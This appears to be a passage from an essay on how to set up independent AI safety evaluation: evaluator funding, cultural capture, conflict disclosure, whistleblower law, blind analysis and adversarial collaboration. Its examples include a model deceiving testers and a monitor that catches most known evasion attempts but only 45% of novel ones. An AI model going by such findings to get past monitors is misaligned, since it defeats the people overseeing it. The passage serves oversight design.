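Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish them. Delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a risk assessment was too optimistic, because publishing that finding puts nobody in danger.

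### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that they provide access and tokens (free use of their models). In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. It still depends on the companies for access, which they can decline to renew.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it pays Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against evaluators having other significant business with the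 companies they assess. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fee may matter little to it as a whole, but the fee might matter more to the people who manage the account.

There is good evidence from another industry that who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

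The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment alone contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney also leaves less room for honest disagreement than judging an AI model. Still, letting somebody else choose the evaluator would be the easiest part of the design to copy, and no frontier company has done it.

### Whether evaluators absorb the culture

An evaluator who has a desk and a laptop at Anthropic and eats lunch with its staff is exposed to the same social influences as Ruth. Nobody has published a measurement of how this affects AI evaluators, and the arrangements are only weeks old.

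Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and to one another. One supervisor told him that "capture" had set in within three weeks of starting the job. The inspectors didn't own the banks' shares, so any capture must have come mostly from access, habit and a wish to keep relations smooth, or from the hope of a later job at a bank.

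METR's November findings don't settle whether evaluators can resist absorbing the culture of a company they study. The findings were unwelcome news shortly before Anthropic's listing, and METR's researchers had been talking to the company's staff for weeks. But Anthropic's staff have long expected AI to speed up its own development, so an evaluator who absorbed their culture wouldn't necessarily become calmer. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and McCandlish said that many of the team's conclusions matched his own. The team had seen strong new evidence, which is probably the main reason it changed its mind, but outsiders who can't see that evidence can't rule out the influence of Anthropic's culture.

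Outside evaluators working inside a company could test whether its culture is biasing them by splitting their team. Three would work at the company while three stayed in their own office and read the same documents. Each group would write down its estimates before talking to the other. If the insiders were consistently more sympathetic to the company's view, even on questions the documents covered equally well for both groups, the team would have some reason to suspect that the culture had influenced them. Short postings would also help, although an evaluator who leaves after four months takes with her much of what she learned about where to look.

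### Disclosing a conflict of interest

A company could state in each risk report how much equity the report's authors hold. Readers could then allow for bias, and the authors might try harder to be fair.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing an adviser's incentives can make the advice worse. In their experiment, people guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each had an adviser who could study the jar up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was higher suggested $20.16, or $24.16 if they knew the guesser would be told about this incentive.

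The guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so their guesses were less accurate. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers examined two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser may exaggerate because she expects people to discount her advice. She may also feel that warning them frees her to pursue her own interests.

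A reader of a risk report would have the same problem as the guessers. If she learned that the author owned $2 million of shares, she wouldn't know whether to raise an estimated 2% risk to 3% or to 10%. But safety researchers might feel less entitled to exaggerate than the advisers in the experiment, because most researchers want readers to know the truth, whereas the advisers were strangers playing for small sums.

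Later work found conditions in which disclosure helps. In the 2011 study, people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it, which is a good reason to publish METR's review together with the company's report. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and their advice improved. A disclosure rule might therefore do more good at a company that also let its evaluators take cash instead of equity.

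### Speaking up together, and legal protection

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* made it less risky for employees to ask publicly for slower development. The first employee to do so risks looking disloyal, but someone who joins 1,100 others risks very little. The organisers of such a letter could also protect early signatories by keeping all the names secret until an agreed number had signed. If 300 people were each willing to sign only alongside at least 200 others, a letter that published names as they came in would get no signatures, because nobody would go first. All 300 would sign if the names stayed secret until there were 201.

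A letter has to be vague enough for hundreds of people to agree to, so it suits a general request to slow down better than an objection to one model. It doesn't help a researcher who is the only person to have seen a bad test result.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, may protect safety researchers who report a danger. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate for such reports against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes most safety researchers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion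 of damage, in a single incident.

A researcher can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give her monthly updates on her report. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

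The act does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients. An employee who took her worries to METR or Apollo would have to rely on other laws or on her company's agreement with the evaluator. The act probably wouldn't have protected Jacob Coxon either, because he worked on pretraining and took his warning to the public.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects more people than California's law, covering contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report within the company or directly to the authorities. They can also go public if earlier reports brought no proper response in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. However, the report must concern a breach of the law, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but lawful would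 have weaker protection than in California. The directive also does not apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London, who are outside the EU.

It is too early to know whether either law has changed what safety researchers report. The number of court cases would be a poor measure, because a law that deters retaliation would lead to few lawsuits.

### Blind analysis

Physicists sometimes hide their results from themselves until they have chosen their method of analysis. *Hide Results to Seek the Truth* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) recommends this practice, called blind analysis, to other sciences. A colleague might add a secret number to all the data or shuffle the labels. Once the researchers have fixed their methods, they undo the change and publish whatever they find.

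Suppose a safety team is comparing a new model with the one already on sale, and the company will release the new model only if it deceives testers in at most five more conversations per thousand than the old one. In 1,000 conversations with each model, the team finds 14 clear cases of deception by the new model and nine by the old. Another ten cases are ambiguous, eight of them from the new model. The new model just passes if the team leaves these out, because the difference is five, but it fails if the team includes them, because the difference rises to 11.

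An analyst who can see these totals knows which rule her colleagues want. So before she sees anything, a colleague mixes the two sets of conversations and divides them at random into two piles. Each pile contains about 11 or 12 clear cases and five ambiguous ones. She reads the ambiguous conversations, decides whether they count, and writes down why. The colleague restores the labels only after she has finished.

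Hiding which model produced each conversation protects one decision from motivated reasoning without relying on the analyst to notice her own motives. It won't help if she recognises the new model's writing style, or if the testers chose easy conversations. Someone also has to keep the key showing which model produced which conversation, a small expense for a company that spends billions on training.

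### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, two people who disagree design a test together, state in advance what each result would mean, and publish the results jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method for disputes over whether the right thing is being measured, which blind analysis can't settle.

The engineer who built a company's monitoring system might believe it catches 90% of hidden actions, while an outside critic believes it catches 50%. They agree to test it on 200 attempts to get past it, 100 that the engineer picks from things models have done before and 100 that the critic invents. They also agree that catching 80% or more of them would support the engineer and catching 60% or less would support the critic, and a third person runs the test.

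The system caught 140 of the 200 attempts, or 70%, which supports neither the engineer's view nor the critic's. But it caught 95 of the engineer's 100 attempts and only 45 of the critic's 100. Each was roughly right about the attacks they had in mind, and they disagree about which kind a future model will use. If the engineer had run the test alone, she would have reported 95% in good faith.

The company would have to give the critic real access and agree to publish the result even if it was bad. The critic would also take a risk, because her friends may dislike a result that favours the company, such as a 95% catch rate for the monitor.

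The method has had less success with distant dangers. In its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute described an attempt with 22 people. Participants worried about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. Neither side moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.
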